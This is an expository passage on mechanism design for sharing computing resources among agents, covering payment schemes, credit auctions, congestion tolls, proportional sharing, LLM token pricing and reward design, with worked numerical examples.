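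Suppose agents R and S want the same slot, which goes to the more valuable job. S's job is always worth 6. R's is worth 10 or 2 with equal probability, and only R knows which. Before R reports, the expected value of this rule is 5 for R and 3 for S.

| R reports | Who runs its job | Payment | R's net payoff if honest | S's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | R | R pays S 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | S | S pays R 3 | 3 | 3 |

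S gets 3 whatever R reports. An honest R gets 5 on average, since its payments cancel out over time. If R reports 10 when its job is worth 2, it gets 2 − 3 = −1 instead of 3.

This mechanism avoids the main drawback of the Clarke payment because no money leaves the group. But the operator has to know in advance how likely each value is and, in a changing environment, how today's choices affect later payoffs. Ng and colleagues adapt the mechanism to learning agents and note that if nobody knows the environment fully, both the central party and the agents have to estimate every agent's valuations from data. This is much more than the central party needs in their basic scheme.

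### Credits instead of money

Universities and companies often share a computing cluster among teams without charging them money. Lin, Onyeze and colleagues point out that asking each team to rate its jobs from 1 to 10 would not work, because teams may interpret the scale differently or always answer 10. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan and colleagues, 2026) presents a dynamic pricing method that Google uses internally to allocate resources for training machine-learning models.

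An artificial currency consists of credits that have no outside value and that agents can spend only on access to the shared resource. In a typical design, each agent i has a fair share φᵢ of the resource, and the shares add up to 1. Each agent starts with φᵢT credits to spend over T rounds. With five equal agents and 100 one-hour rounds, each agent starts with 20 credits. The agents then bid their credits round by round.

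Credit auctions create different incentives from auctions with money because leftover credits are worthless, whereas an agent can spend leftover money on something else. In the last round of a credit auction, an agent does best to bid all its remaining credits, even for a job worth 1. The Groves proof no longer applies because the agent's payoff in that round is vᵢ rather than vᵢ − pᵢ.

In earlier rounds, a credit is worth whatever it can buy later. If an agent expects each credit it saves to bring it 2 units of value, it should bid 3 credits for a job worth 6 units. Dividing every valuation by the same number is called a pacing strategy. Each agent divides by a different number, so a bid in credits shows how a job compares only with the same agent's other jobs. The operator therefore can't tell which allocation has the highest welfare, even if it sees every bid.

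Researchers therefore often measure each agent's success separately, against its ideal utility, which is what it would get if it could use the resource in its best rounds, up to its fair share. Suppose five agents share a server that runs one job an hour, and each agent has a job worth 10 in a random fifth of the hours and no job in the rest. Each agent's ideal utility is 2 per hour.

No rule can give all five agents their ideal utility if jobs cannot wait. The chance that no agent has a valuable job in a given hour is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the server can run a valuable job in only about 67% of hours. If the operator treats the agents equally, each gets at most about 67% of its ideal utility. As the number of agents grows, this limit falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

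### A floor when jobs cannot wait

Lin, Fikioris and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies*, come close to this limit with a simple mechanism. Each agent's values vary at random from round to round, and the operator doesn't need to know how. In each round, an agent either asks for the item or stays out, and the operator picks a winner at random from those who ask. If k agents ask, the winner pays

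(8/3) · k/(k + 1)

credits. That is 1.33 if nobody else asked, 1.78 if one other agent did, and close to 2.67 if many did. Agents without credits can no longer ask.

The paper recommends that an agent ask for the resource whenever its value is in the top φᵢ of its own distribution, where φᵢ is the agent's share. An agent with a one-fifth share would ask in the fifth of rounds when it values the resource most. This guarantees the agent at least 62.5% of its ideal utility, minus a small loss per round that vanishes as the number of rounds grows, even if all the others work together to harm it.

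This follows from the price formula. If k other agents ask in the same round, our agent loses with probability k/(k + 1). The others can't foresee when it will ask, so they also have to ask in rounds when it doesn't, and each of those rounds costs them 8/3 × k/(k + 1) credits in total. Each credit therefore buys the same amount of obstruction, whatever k is. Since the others have fewer than T credits between them, they can make our agent lose at most 3/8 of its requests.

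The agent's own credits also have to last. If its share is small, the worst case for its budget is facing one rival in three-quarters of the rounds, when it pays an average of 1.6 credits per win. With a 1% share of 10,000 rounds, the agent has 100 credits and asks about 100 times, but can afford only 62.5 wins. A higher price would make it harder for the others to obstruct the agent, but would use up the agent's credits sooner.

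Earlier mechanisms used first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid in credits. The best strategy known for these auctions secured about 59% of ideal utility, and no strategy that bids the same way every round can secure more than 60%. The new mechanism does better partly because an opponent can only ask for the resource or stay out, which leaves it fewer ways to do harm.

However, the recommended strategy isn't an equilibrium. If everyone follows it, some credits remain unspent, so an agent gains by asking for the resource more often. With equal shares, raising prices by about 2% removes all of this gain except a part that vanishes over many rounds. Each agent then gets at least 63% of its ideal utility if all follow the strategy, and about 61% whatever the others do.

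### A floor when jobs can wait

In the scheduling mechanism of Lin, Onyeze and colleagues, a server runs one job per period, and n agents with equal shares each receive a new job every period. A job that doesn't run expires with probability δ and otherwise stays in its owner's queue. Only the owner knows which jobs are in its queue and what they are worth.

Each agent reports how many high-valued jobs it has, meaning jobs in the top 1/n of its own distribution. The operator gives the server to a random agent among those that report at least one. If everyone is honest, this rule guarantees each agent a fraction of its ideal utility, and even a fully informed planner could not guarantee a larger fraction across all distributions. The fraction is about 63% when there are many agents and jobs expire immediately. Over a long horizon, it approaches 100% as jobs last longer. A lottery that ignores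 reports can leave an agent with 5% of its ideal utility or less when there are 200 agents and a 10% chance of expiry.

To discourage exaggeration, the operator keeps a virtual debt account for every ordered pair of agents. The idea comes from the guaranteed utility mechanism, but nobody pays money or credits. When an agent reports, the operator calculates how the report changes the number of high-valued jobs each other agent can expect to run. If another agent loses, the reporting agent's debt to it grows, and if the other agent gains, the debt shrinks. An agent whose debt to anyone exceeds a limit has to report zero until that debt falls back within the limit.

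Suppose two agents share the server, jobs expire immediately, and each agent has a high-valued job half the time. Before either agent reports, each can expect to run 3/8 of a high-valued job per period. If the first agent to report claims to have such a job, the other's expectation falls by 1/8, to 1/4, and the first agent's debt rises by the same amount. If it reports no such job, the other's expectation rises to 1/2, and the first agent's debt falls by 1/8. An honest agent's debt is therefore equally likely to rise or fall. An agent that always claims a high-valued job eventually reaches the debt limit, and after that it can claim one in only about half of all periods.

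Calculating these effects is harder when jobs wait, because one report can change who gets the server many periods later. The operator estimates them by running two simulations, one starting from the actual report and the other from a typical honest report, with the same random numbers wherever possible. It stops once both reach the same state, or after a set number of periods, and compares how many jobs each agent has run in the two simulations. For a fixed δ, the average computing time per period grows with n² but not with the length of the horizon.

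Even if all the others collude, an honest agent gets the planner's fraction of its ideal utility, minus a total loss that grows roughly in proportion to √(nT) for n agents over T periods. The loss per period shrinks as T grows, but it can be large when T is small. With five agents and 10,000 periods, √(nT) is about 224, while each agent's fair share is 2,000 periods. With 24 periods, it is about 11, and the fair share is less than 5. The true loss also includes constants and logarithmic factors, so the guarantee means little for a cluster that agents share by the hour for a single day.

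Honesty isn't always an equilibrium here either. An agent may have so few valuable jobs that some in its top 1/n are worth nothing. If it departs from the recommended strategy by not reporting those, the others' queues clear faster, and it can run more of its valuable jobs. The honest agents still keep their guarantee.

### When agents share access but not the budget

*Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (Onyeze, Lin and colleagues, 2025) considers resources such as telescope data, which several research groups can use at once. The operator can provide the good in only a limited number of periods, for example because money or energy is limited. The operator can also exclude groups, so within each period these are club goods, although the paper calls them excludable public goods.

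Each agent gets credits in proportion to its share, and the agents that use the good in a period must together pay at least one credit. The simplest rule provides the good if bids add up to at least 1 and splits the one-credit cost in proportion to the bids. This rule has the free-riding problem of public goods, because an agent can sometimes bid less and pay less for the same access. If three agents bid 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the third pays 0.25. If it bids 0.1 instead, the bids still add up to 1, and it pays only 0.1.

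A truthful rule by Hervé Moulin and Scott Shenker removes the gain from lying. The operator offers access at an equal share of the cost, drops anyone who bids less than that share, and recalculates the share for those who remain. In the example, the agent that bids 0.3 drops out at a price of 1/3, the one that bids 0.4 at 1/2, and the one that bids 0.5 at 1. Nobody gets access, although the bids add up to 1.2 and the cost is only 1. The rule therefore sometimes turns down a good that is worth its cost.

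Onyeze and colleagues assume that agents use pacing strategies, which they consider natural for AI agents and automatic bidders. Because values have no common unit without money, they judge the outcome by whether it is in the core rather than by welfare. An outcome is in the core if no group of agents could use its own share of the resource in a way that makes every member better off. Suppose five teams with equal shares can collect telescope data on ten nights. Any three teams are together entitled to six nights. If all three would prefer six nights of their own choosing to the actual schedule, the schedule is not in the core.

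Under the proportional rule, if agents can use only pacing strategies, there is an equilibrium whose outcome is in the core, apart from an error that vanishes over many periods. With the truthful rule, no agent gains appreciably from any other strategy either, but the outcome is only approximately in the core. The approximation factor is at most

1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n − 1,

where 0 would be exact. It is 1.28 for five agents and about 4.19 for a hundred, so the guarantee weakens in larger groups. The number comes from cases like the one above. If the bids are just below 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the truthful rule excludes everyone, although the bids add up to nearly 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and the good costs only 1.

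These results concern an equilibrium in which agents make their credits last until the end. Onyeze and colleagues acknowledge that if others bid aggressively and run out early, an agent's best response may be to do the same, because it will have nobody to share costs with later. The paper does not show that agents will avoid bidding this way, and it does not guarantee a minimum payoff to an agent whose partners bid badly.

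### Welfare, floors and stability

The mechanisms pursue different aims and make different demands on the agents and the operator.

| Mechanism | Means of payment | Main guarantee | What the guarantee requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic pivot mechanism | Money | Highest expected total welfare | Honest agents and a good forecast |
| Guaranteed utility mechanism | Money between agents | An expected payoff for each honest agent | Known probabilities of values and later events |
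| Competitive subsidies | Credits | A floor of 62.5% of ideal utility | Many rounds |
| Pairwise compensation for scheduling | Virtual debts | A floor at the best fraction a planner could promise, less a loss | Many periods |
| Pacing for shareable goods | Credits | Approximate stability against groups | A particular equilibrium |

Guaranteeing each agent a floor can conflict with maximizing welfare. Suppose agents A to E use the two-slot server every hour, and the value of each agent's job stays the same. The dynamic pivot mechanism would run A's and B's jobs every hour, for a welfare of 18. With equal credits, all five agents can buy the same number of slots, so each agent's job runs in 2/5 of the hours and average welfare is 11.2, as in a free lottery. The agents' spending can't show that A's jobs matter more than E's, because A and E have the same budget and can spend it only on this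 server.

Credits do better than a lottery when each agent's values change over time. If two agents share one slot a day and take turns having a job worth 10 while the other's is worth 1, a lottery yields 5.5 a day on average. With credits, each agent can save for the days when its job is worth 10, and the slot yields 10 a day. If the agents are equally important and draw their values from the same distribution, a floor for each agent also limits the loss of welfare. For competitive subsidies, the price of anarchy (equilibrium welfare divided by optimal welfare) is then at least 0.625 over many rounds.

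## Can tolls or proportional shares replace Groves payments?

Groves payments require a lot of information and computation. On the two-slot server, each agent reports one number, but on a link whose bandwidth can be divided in any way, it must report what every possible amount is worth to it. To calculate Clarke payments, the operator must solve one optimisation problem for the whole group and one with each agent left out, which means six problems for five agents and 1,001 for a thousand. *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2026) calls such payments "completely impractical" for allocating resources.

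Tolls and proportional sharing are simpler than Groves payments. With a toll, the operator charges for use without asking agents how much they value the resource. With proportional sharing, each agent submits a single bid and gets a share in proportion to it. In *A Scalable Network Resource Allocation Mechanism With Bounded Efficiency Loss*, Johari and Tsitsiklis (2006) want a pricing rule that is simple enough for a large network and leads to an efficient equilibrium. Some rules meet both aims if users take prices as given, but not if users anticipate how their own actions change the price.

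If the operator of the two-slot server doesn't know the agents' values, it could look for a suitable fixed toll by trial and error. It would raise the toll after any hour in which more than two agents ask for a slot and lower it after any hour in which a slot stays empty. This takes time and works only if values stay roughly the same from hour to hour.

### Pigou's example

The standard argument for tolls goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 described a choice between two roads. To use servers instead of roads, suppose 1,000 users each send one request to one of two servers. The first server always takes 1 minute. The second takes x/1000 minutes if x users choose it.

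The second server is never slower than the first, and it is faster unless all 1,000 users choose it, so each user does best by choosing it. All of them then wait one minute, for a total of 1,000 minutes.

If x users choose the second server and the rest choose the first, the total delay is

x²/1000 + (1,000 − x).

The total wait is lowest at x = 500, where half the users wait half a minute and the others wait a minute, which adds up to 750 minutes. The price of anarchy, here the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost, is 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that it never exceeds 4/3 when delays are linear and each user adds a negligible share of the load.

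A toll equal to the delay a user imposes on others restores the optimum. When x users choose the second server, each adds 1/1000 of a minute to the delay of the other x − 1, so the toll is worth (x − 1)/1000 minutes. Delay and toll together total (2x − 1)/1000 minutes, which is less than 1 minute when x is at most 500. Exactly 500 users therefore choose the second server.

Users gain almost nothing from the toll unless they get the money back. Those on the second server wait half a minute and pay a toll worth 0.499 minutes, which is hardly better than waiting a full minute. The operator collects tolls worth 249.5 of the 250 minutes saved. It could divide the money equally among all 1,000 users with little effect on their choices, because a user's own toll raises its rebate by only a thousandth of that toll. An equal rebate is much more harmful with only five agents, as on the two-slot server,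 where C could gain by exaggerating.

To set the toll, the operator needs to know the number of users and how delay depends on load, but it doesn't need reports from users. It also has to convert minutes into money, which is easy only if a minute costs every user the same. Otherwise, the toll should equal the others' combined cost of waiting, which the operator has to estimate.

### When the users are large

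Suppose two companies each control 500 of the requests, and each wants to minimise the total delay of its own. Without a toll, each sends about 333 requests to the second server, because sending more would add more delay to its other requests there than it would save. The total delay is about 778 minutes, close to the optimum of 750.

The toll from Pigou's example no longer helps, because it charges a company for the delay that its requests cause one another, which the company already bears. Each company now sends about 167 requests to the second server, and the total delay is again about 778 minutes. The operator can correct this by charging each company only for delaying the other company's requests, but it must then know which requests have the same owner, as with Clarke payments.

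A second problem remains even if every agent has only one request. The usual model for studying it is the atomic congestion game, in which each agent is a single unit large enough to affect the others. Each agent chooses one of its options, and each option is a set of resources, such as the links on a route. If k agents use resource e, each of them bears a cost ℓₑ(k). With a toll τₑ(k), agent i's cost is

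Cᵢ = Σ [ℓₑ(kₑ) + τₑ(kₑ)],

summed over the resources it uses. The system's cost is the sum of all agents' costs without tolls, since tolls only move money.

The toll that charges an agent for the delay it causes others is the marginal-cost toll,

τ(k) = (k − 1) [ℓ(k) − ℓ(k − 1)].

Adding the agent's own delay to the toll gives kℓ(k) − (k − 1)ℓ(k − 1), which is how much the agent raises the total delay on the resource. If one agent changes its route, its delay plus tolls therefore changes by exactly as much as the system's total delay. Marginal-contribution rewards create the same incentive. The best allocation is always an equilibrium, since no single move can improve on it. But a poor allocation can also be an equilibrium if only a joint move by several agents would improve it.

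This can happen in a network with two agents, U and V. Each has a direct link to a data centre, but can also take a detour over two other links of its own and then the other agent's direct link. Every link takes k minutes to cross if k agents use it.

| | Total delay | U's cost if it stays, with toll | U's cost if it changes route, with toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take their direct links | 2 | 1 | 5 |
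| Both take detours | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose both agents take detours. If U returned to its direct link, it would share that link with V. Without a toll, U would return because its trip would take 2 minutes instead of 3. V has the same reason to return, so the only equilibrium is for both to use their direct links. The marginal-cost toll would charge U an extra minute for delaying V, so returning would save it nothing. The pair of detours therefore becomes a second equilibrium, with three times the lowest possible delay. This equilibrium doesn't depend on the tie. If the extra links took 0.9k minutes each, U's detour would take 2.8 minutes, and U would strictly prefer to stay on it.

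Marginal-cost tolls give agents the same incentives as Groves payments, but the agents must find the best outcome themselves rather than have the operator impose it.

### Better tolls for the worst case

*Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) calculates how bad equilibria can be under different tolls. A local toll depends only on the resource it applies to. A global toll can also depend on the other resources and on the options open to each agent. The table shows the price of anarchy, which is the ratio of the worst equilibrium's total cost to the lowest possible total cost, so 1 would be perfect. The linear column covers costs with a fixed part and a part proportional to load, and the other two allow terms up to the second and fourth power of load.

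| Toll | Linear | Quadratic | Fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 9.58 | 267.64 |
| Marginal-cost toll | 3.00 | 13.00 | 391.00 |
| Best fixed local toll | 2.15 | 5.33 | 89.41 |
| Best load-dependent local toll | 2.012 | 5.101 | 55.452 |
| Global toll from earlier work | 2 | 5 | 52 |

In the worst case, the marginal-cost toll is worse than no toll in every column. Local tolls do nearly as well as global ones with much less information, and they can stay the same when an agent's destination changes or the operator adds a resource elsewhere. The even simpler fixed tolls do well when delay rises slowly with load, but less well when it rises steeply.

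The two-agent network shows why a fixed toll can help. For a link that takes k minutes, Paccagnan and colleagues' formula gives a fixed toll of about 0.87 minutes. A detour uses three links, so it incurs the toll three times and totals 5.60 minutes. Returning to the direct link totals 2.87 minutes, so the bad equilibrium disappears.

To find the best load-dependent toll, the operator chooses the cost including toll, f(k), for every load k. Consider one resource, and compare an equilibrium with the best allocation. Let x be the number of agents that use the resource in both, y the number that use it only in the equilibrium, and z the number that use it only in the best allocation. For all possible values of x, y and z, the operator requires

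(x + z) ℓ(x + z) − ρ (x + y) ℓ(x + y) + y f(x + y) − z f(x + y + 1) ≥ 0

and makes ρ as large as possible. The proof that this limits the damage takes three steps.

1. The first term is the resource's cost in the best allocation, and the second is ρ times its cost in the equilibrium.
2. Summed over all resources, the last two terms are the agents' total cost in equilibrium minus what each would pay if it alone switched to its route in the best allocation. This difference cannot be positive, because no agent gains by switching from an equilibrium.
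3. The lowest possible cost is therefore at least ρ times the equilibrium cost, so the price of anarchy is at most 1/ρ.

The unknowns ρ and f(k) appear only linearly, so standard linear programming software can find them quickly. If a resource's delay is a sum of simpler functions, its toll is the corresponding sum of their tolls, so an operator can compute the simpler functions' tolls once and look them up later. Paccagnan and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight, meaning some networks come arbitrarily close to it.

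The resulting tolls are quite different from marginal-cost tolls. For a link that takes k minutes when k agents use it, one version charges each agent about 1.01, 1.02, 1.06, 1.19 and 1.41 minutes at loads of one to five, compared with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the marginal-cost toll. Even an agent alone on a link pays a full minute, which discourages long detours, while the toll on a busy link is only a little higher. A toll this high on an empty link makes sense only if every agent has to use some route. If agents could keep their jobs at home, the toll would deter some of them from using an empty link.

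Tolls designed for the worst network can also do badly on an ordinary one. In Pigou's example, this version would charge about 1.01 minutes on the first server, where delay and toll would total 2.01 minutes per user. On the second server, they would total only about 1.2 minutes even with all 1,000 users there, so everyone would stay and the total delay would remain at 1,000 minutes. An operator with many small users should therefore prefer the marginal-cost toll despite its poor ranking in the table. Paccagnan and colleagues leave open how focusing on the worst case affects more optimistic measures of performance.

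The gap between large and small agents closes as more agents join a fixed network, provided each agent's effect on the load of the links it uses becomes negligible. But Paccagnan and Gairing (2021) warn in *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* that this may take a very large number of agents.

### Why a ratio of 2 is hard to beat

For linear costs, the global toll in the table still allows an equilibrium with twice the lowest possible cost. Paccagnan and Gairing prove that finding an allocation within any factor below 2 of the lowest cost is NP-hard, so no practical method can guarantee a better ratio for every network, even if the operator chooses every agent's route.

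For a general delay function ℓ, the factor is the largest value, over all whole numbers x, of

E[P ℓ(P)] / (x ℓ(x)),

where P is a random load that follows a Poisson distribution with mean x. This distribution describes the number of agents on a resource when many agents choose it independently, each with a small probability. The formula therefore compares the expected cost of a load that varies around x with the cost of a load of exactly x. If ℓ(x) = x, then E[P²] = x² + x, so the ratio is 1 + 1/x, which is highest at x = 1, where it equals 2.

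Paccagnan and Gairing also compute tolls that match this limit as closely as the operator wants. First, they let agents split fractionally among their options, and they replace each resource's cost with its expected cost under a Poisson load. This makes the allocation problem convex, so a computer can solve it efficiently. They then use the solution to set the tolls. To use this method, the operator has to know every agent's options.

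The limit is less severe if most of the delay doesn't depend on load. Suppose a request takes 10 seconds alone and every other request on the same server adds 1 second. The factor is then 1.1, and suitable tolls keep the total delay in every equilibrium within about 10% of the minimum.

These guarantees also cover agents that learn by trial and error, if each does about as well in the long run as it would have by always choosing its best single option. Programs that choose servers repeatedly can meet this condition without ever settling into a Nash equilibrium.

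An operator using Groves payments faces the same hard optimisation problem. If it settles for an approximate solution, the mechanism may also stop being truthful, as with the greedy rule on the two-slot server. A toll doesn't use reports, so agents have nothing to misreport, but the operator also doesn't learn which jobs matter most. The congestion-game model treats a minute of delay as equally bad for every agent, so its guarantees don't mean that the most valuable jobs run first.

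### Sharing in proportion to bids

The Kelly mechanism, which Frank Kelly proposed in 1997, takes differences in value into account. It divides a resource of capacity C, such as bandwidth. Each agent i submits a bid xᵢ, which it pays in full. If X is the sum of the bids, agent i gets

dᵢ = (xᵢ/X) C,

so everyone pays the same price per unit, X/C. *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* (2015) notes that several distributed systems have used the mechanism to allocate computing resources.

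Suppose first that agents take the price as given and that their valuations are concave, meaning each further unit is worth no more than the one before. Each agent then buys until one more unit is worth exactly the price to it. Since all face the same price, the last unit is worth the same to every agent that gets any, so moving capacity between agents cannot raise welfare and the allocation is fully efficient.

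But an agent that bids more also raises the price of everything it buys. If C = 1 and Uᵢ(d) is the value of a share d to agent i, an agent that anticipates this effect bids until

Uᵢ′(dᵢ)(1 − dᵢ) = X.

An agent with half the resource therefore acts as if another unit were worth half its true value. An agent with 1% of the resource discounts that value by only 1%, so the problem again comes from large agents.

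*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) gives language models a game in which two agents each value the whole resource at 2. In equilibrium, each bids 0.5 and gets half the resource, which is worth 1 to it, for a net payoff of 0.5. If one agent raised its bid to 0.6, its share would rise to 0.545, worth 1.09, but its net payoff would fall to 0.49. If both took the price as given, each would bid 1 and gain nothing. Welfare is 2 in both cases because the agents value the resource equally, so anticipating their effect on the price reduces only the operator's revenue here.

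Welfare falls if the agents' values differ. Suppose one large agent values the whole resource at 2, and many tiny agents value it at 1. The tiny agents bid until the price is 1. At that price, the large agent takes only half the resource, since 2 × (1 − 1/2) = 1. Welfare is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, although giving everything to the large agent would yield 2.

*Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (Johari and Tsitsiklis, 2004) proves that welfare in equilibrium is, at worst, 3/4 of the maximum, even on a network where agents bid separately for each link. A follow-up, *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game: The Case of Elastic Supply*, considers links that can supply more at a higher cost, and finds that the agents' value minus the cost of supply can fall about 34% short of the maximum.

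The bound of 3/4 requires concave valuations, but valuations for jobs on the two-slot server aren't concave because half a job is worth nothing. The operator could instead treat each agent's share as its chance of winning a slot. Suppose only one slot is available for an hour and every agent pays its bid whether it wins or not. If the agents care only about average results, the equilibrium is as follows.

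| Agent | Value of its job | Bid | Chance of the slot | Expected net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2.50 | 49% | 2.39 |
| B | 8 | 1.85 | 36% | 1.05 |
| C | 6 | 0.76 | 15% | 0.13 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Expected welfare is 8.68, compared with 10 if A's job always ran. The operator collects 5.11, so the agents keep 3.57. With the Clarke payment of 8, they would keep 2. If the agents own the server together and cannot get the payments back, the less efficient rule leaves them better off.

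To find these bids, however, each agent has to know or learn how much the others will bid, which is unnecessary in a truthful mechanism. *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* gives a weaker guarantee of about 38% of the best possible welfare when agents are unsure of one another's valuations, although actual losses may be smaller.

Other rules lose less welfare and still need only one bid from each agent. *The efficiency of resource allocation mechanisms for budget-constrained users* (2017) describes one by Sujay Sanghavi and Bruce Hajek that changes how bids turn into shares. With two agents, it guarantees at least 7/8 of the best possible welfare, the highest guarantee possible when agents pay what they bid. Some mechanisms that keep proportional shares but change the payments are fully efficient in equilibrium, as long as agents have no budget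 limits.

### Prices for language-model capacity

Companies that serve language models usually charge per token. In their survey *Token Economics for LLM Agents*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that every job a provider admits raises the load for others, and that a flat price per token cannot reflect this. Two requests with the same number of tokens may cause very different delays, depending on when they arrive and how much earlier work the server can reuse.

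A standard queueing model shows how much timing can matter. Suppose a server can complete ten requests a minute on average, with random arrivals and processing times.

| Requests per minute | Average time for a request | Total delay that one more request causes others |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 8 | 30 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 9 | 1 minute | 9 minutes |

The same request does 45 times as much harm to others at 90% load as at 50%, so a flat price would be too low at 90% load, too high at 50%, or both.

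He et al. argue that commercial providers approximate a congestion price in several ways. OpenAI gives a 50% discount on requests that can wait up to 24 hours. Anthropic and Google sell guaranteed capacity, measured in tokens per minute, at a premium. Customers reveal how urgent their jobs are by choosing between these offers. If immediate service costs 10 and delayed service costs 5, an owner pays for speed only if waiting would cost it more than 5. The provider learns less than it would from a full report, but it can move less urgent jobs away from busy hours.

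Providers also charge less for text that a server has recently processed and can reuse from its cache. According to the survey, Anthropic charges 10% of the normal input price for such text, after adding a 25% surcharge when the server first stores it, while OpenAI charges 50% less for repeated prompt openings. These discounts reflect the computing time saved, which also reduces delay for others.

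The evidence that He and colleagues cite does not fully support the claim that these prices approximate a congestion toll. A 50% batch discount is the same in quiet and busy hours, so a customer who sends an urgent request to an idle server pays the premium even though the request delays nobody. The studies cited for congestion pricing deal with general queues and road traffic, including London's congestion charge. Another source, *Efficient LLM Scheduling by Learning to Rank* (Fu and colleagues, 2024), covers the order in which a server processes requests, not what the provider charges. A provider can shorten waits through better scheduling without giving customers any reason to send fewer requests.

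The most relevant older study is Pinhas Naor's *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls* (1969), in which customers see the length of a queue before deciding whether to join it. Suppose jobs arrive at random at a rate of 60 an hour, and the server takes an average of one minute per job. A finished job is worth 5.50, and every minute in the system costs its owner 1. Without a toll, owners join if at most four jobs are ahead of theirs. With a toll of 3, they join if at most one is ahead. The server then completes about 40 jobs an hour instead of 50, but welfare rises from 125 to 160 an hour because the jobs spend much less time waiting.

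*Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification* (2026) applies the same principle directly to language models. It calculates a congestion price for each model, which includes the waiting cost of an additional job and the cost of the delay that job imposes on others. Given these prices, the router can find the cheapest plan for each type of job separately. But the prices depend on load, so the chosen plans must also produce the loads on which the prices are based. Prices alone may not ensure this. At the optimum in Pigou's example, delay plus toll is about one minute on both servers, so a router that only minimized cost could send all requests to either one. It must also send half of them to each. An operator that controls the router can use such prices in its calculations without charging anyone.

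## What reward should designers give to agents they build themselves?

A company that builds its own agents can set each agent's reward directly instead of charging tolls. Dividing the group's welfare among the users leads agents to overuse a congestible resource. If each agent's reward is instead what it adds to the group's welfare, agents stop adding to the use of the resource when more use would lower that welfare. When agents choose among several resources, however, this reward can leave them stuck in a poor allocation, and designers can compute reward rules with better guarantees.

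### Four rewards for one resource

Suppose a company has twelve identical agents in a commons game where each can use a shared resource or stay out. If k agents use it, each user produces 10 − k, so welfare is W(k) = k(10 − k). Each additional user reduces every other user's output by 1.

| Users | Welfare | Equal share of each user | Marginal contribution of each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
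| 4 | 24 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 24 | 4 | −1 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | −7 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | −9 |

An equal-share reward gives each user W(k)/k = 10 − k and gives 0 to agents that stay out. A ninth user still gains 1 by joining, and a tenth gets 0, the same as staying out. The resource therefore has nine or ten users in equilibrium, and welfare is 9 or 0 instead of the maximum of 25.

In this example, equal shares are also Shapley shares. An agent's Shapley share, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is its marginal contribution averaged over all orders in which the agents could join. The first agent to join adds 9 to welfare, and the next four add 7, 5, 3 and 1. Each agent is equally likely to take each place in the order, so its average contribution is 5.

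The marginal-contribution reward treats every user as if it had joined last. Each user gets

W(k) − W(k − 1) = 11 − 2k.

A fifth user gets a reward of 1, but a sixth would get −1, so entry stops at five users and welfare is 25. The fifth user's reward is its equal share of 5 minus the loss of 4 that it imposes on the other four users. In general, the kth user's reward is its share, 10 − k, minus the loss it imposes on the others, k − 1, which equals 11 − 2k.

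A team reward gives all twelve agents W(k), including those that stay out. A sixth user would lower every agent's reward, including its own, from 25 to 24, so entry again stops at five. If only users received W(k), however, agents would keep joining as long as welfare was positive, and the resource would again have nine or ten users.

Unlike the marginal-contribution reward, the Clarke payment accounts for how the other agents would change their choices if the agent were absent. If the company had only five agents, the payment would be 24 − 20 = 4, the same loss as in the marginal-contribution reward. With twelve agents, an idle agent could take the absent agent's place and the others could still reach 25, so the payment is 25 − 20 = 5. This leaves the user with 0 instead of 1. Both rules create the same incentive because each subtracts from total welfare an amount that the agent cannot change,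 24 for the marginal-contribution reward and 25 for the Clarke payment.

The rules differ more when agents are not identical. Suppose the company built agents A to E, and the two-slot server runs the best two jobs they submit.

| Agent | Value of its job | Equal share | Shapley share | Marginal contribution | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 4 | 18 |
| B | 8 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 2 | 18 |
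| C | 6 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0 | 18 |
| D | 3 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 0 | 18 |
| E | 1 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 18 |
| Total | | 18 | 18 | 6 | 90 |

Each agent's marginal contribution equals its net payoff with Clarke payments, because the server would run C's job if A or B submitted nothing. If the freed slot stayed empty, A's marginal contribution would be 10 and B's would be 8. C gets a Shapley share of 3.4 even though its job doesn't run, because C adds to welfare whenever it joins before at least one of A and B.

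Shapley shares can be hard to compute when agents differ. In general, a designer needs to know the welfare of every possible group, which means 32 groups for five agents and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. A marginal contribution takes only one extra calculation per agent.

### Rewards that agents can learn from

With one resource, team rewards and marginal contributions lead to the same equilibrium, but agents that learn by trial and error may reach it much faster with marginal contributions. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, explain why. The paper, which first appeared in 2002, judges rewards by two criteria:

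- **Factoredness:** a change in one agent's behaviour raises its own reward if and only if it raises the world utility, the score of the whole system.
- **Learnability:** an agent's reward responds mainly to its own actions rather than to what everyone else does.

Rewards can add up to the world utility without being factored. For example, equal shares always add up to W(k), but an agent that joins five others gains 4 while lowering welfare by 1.

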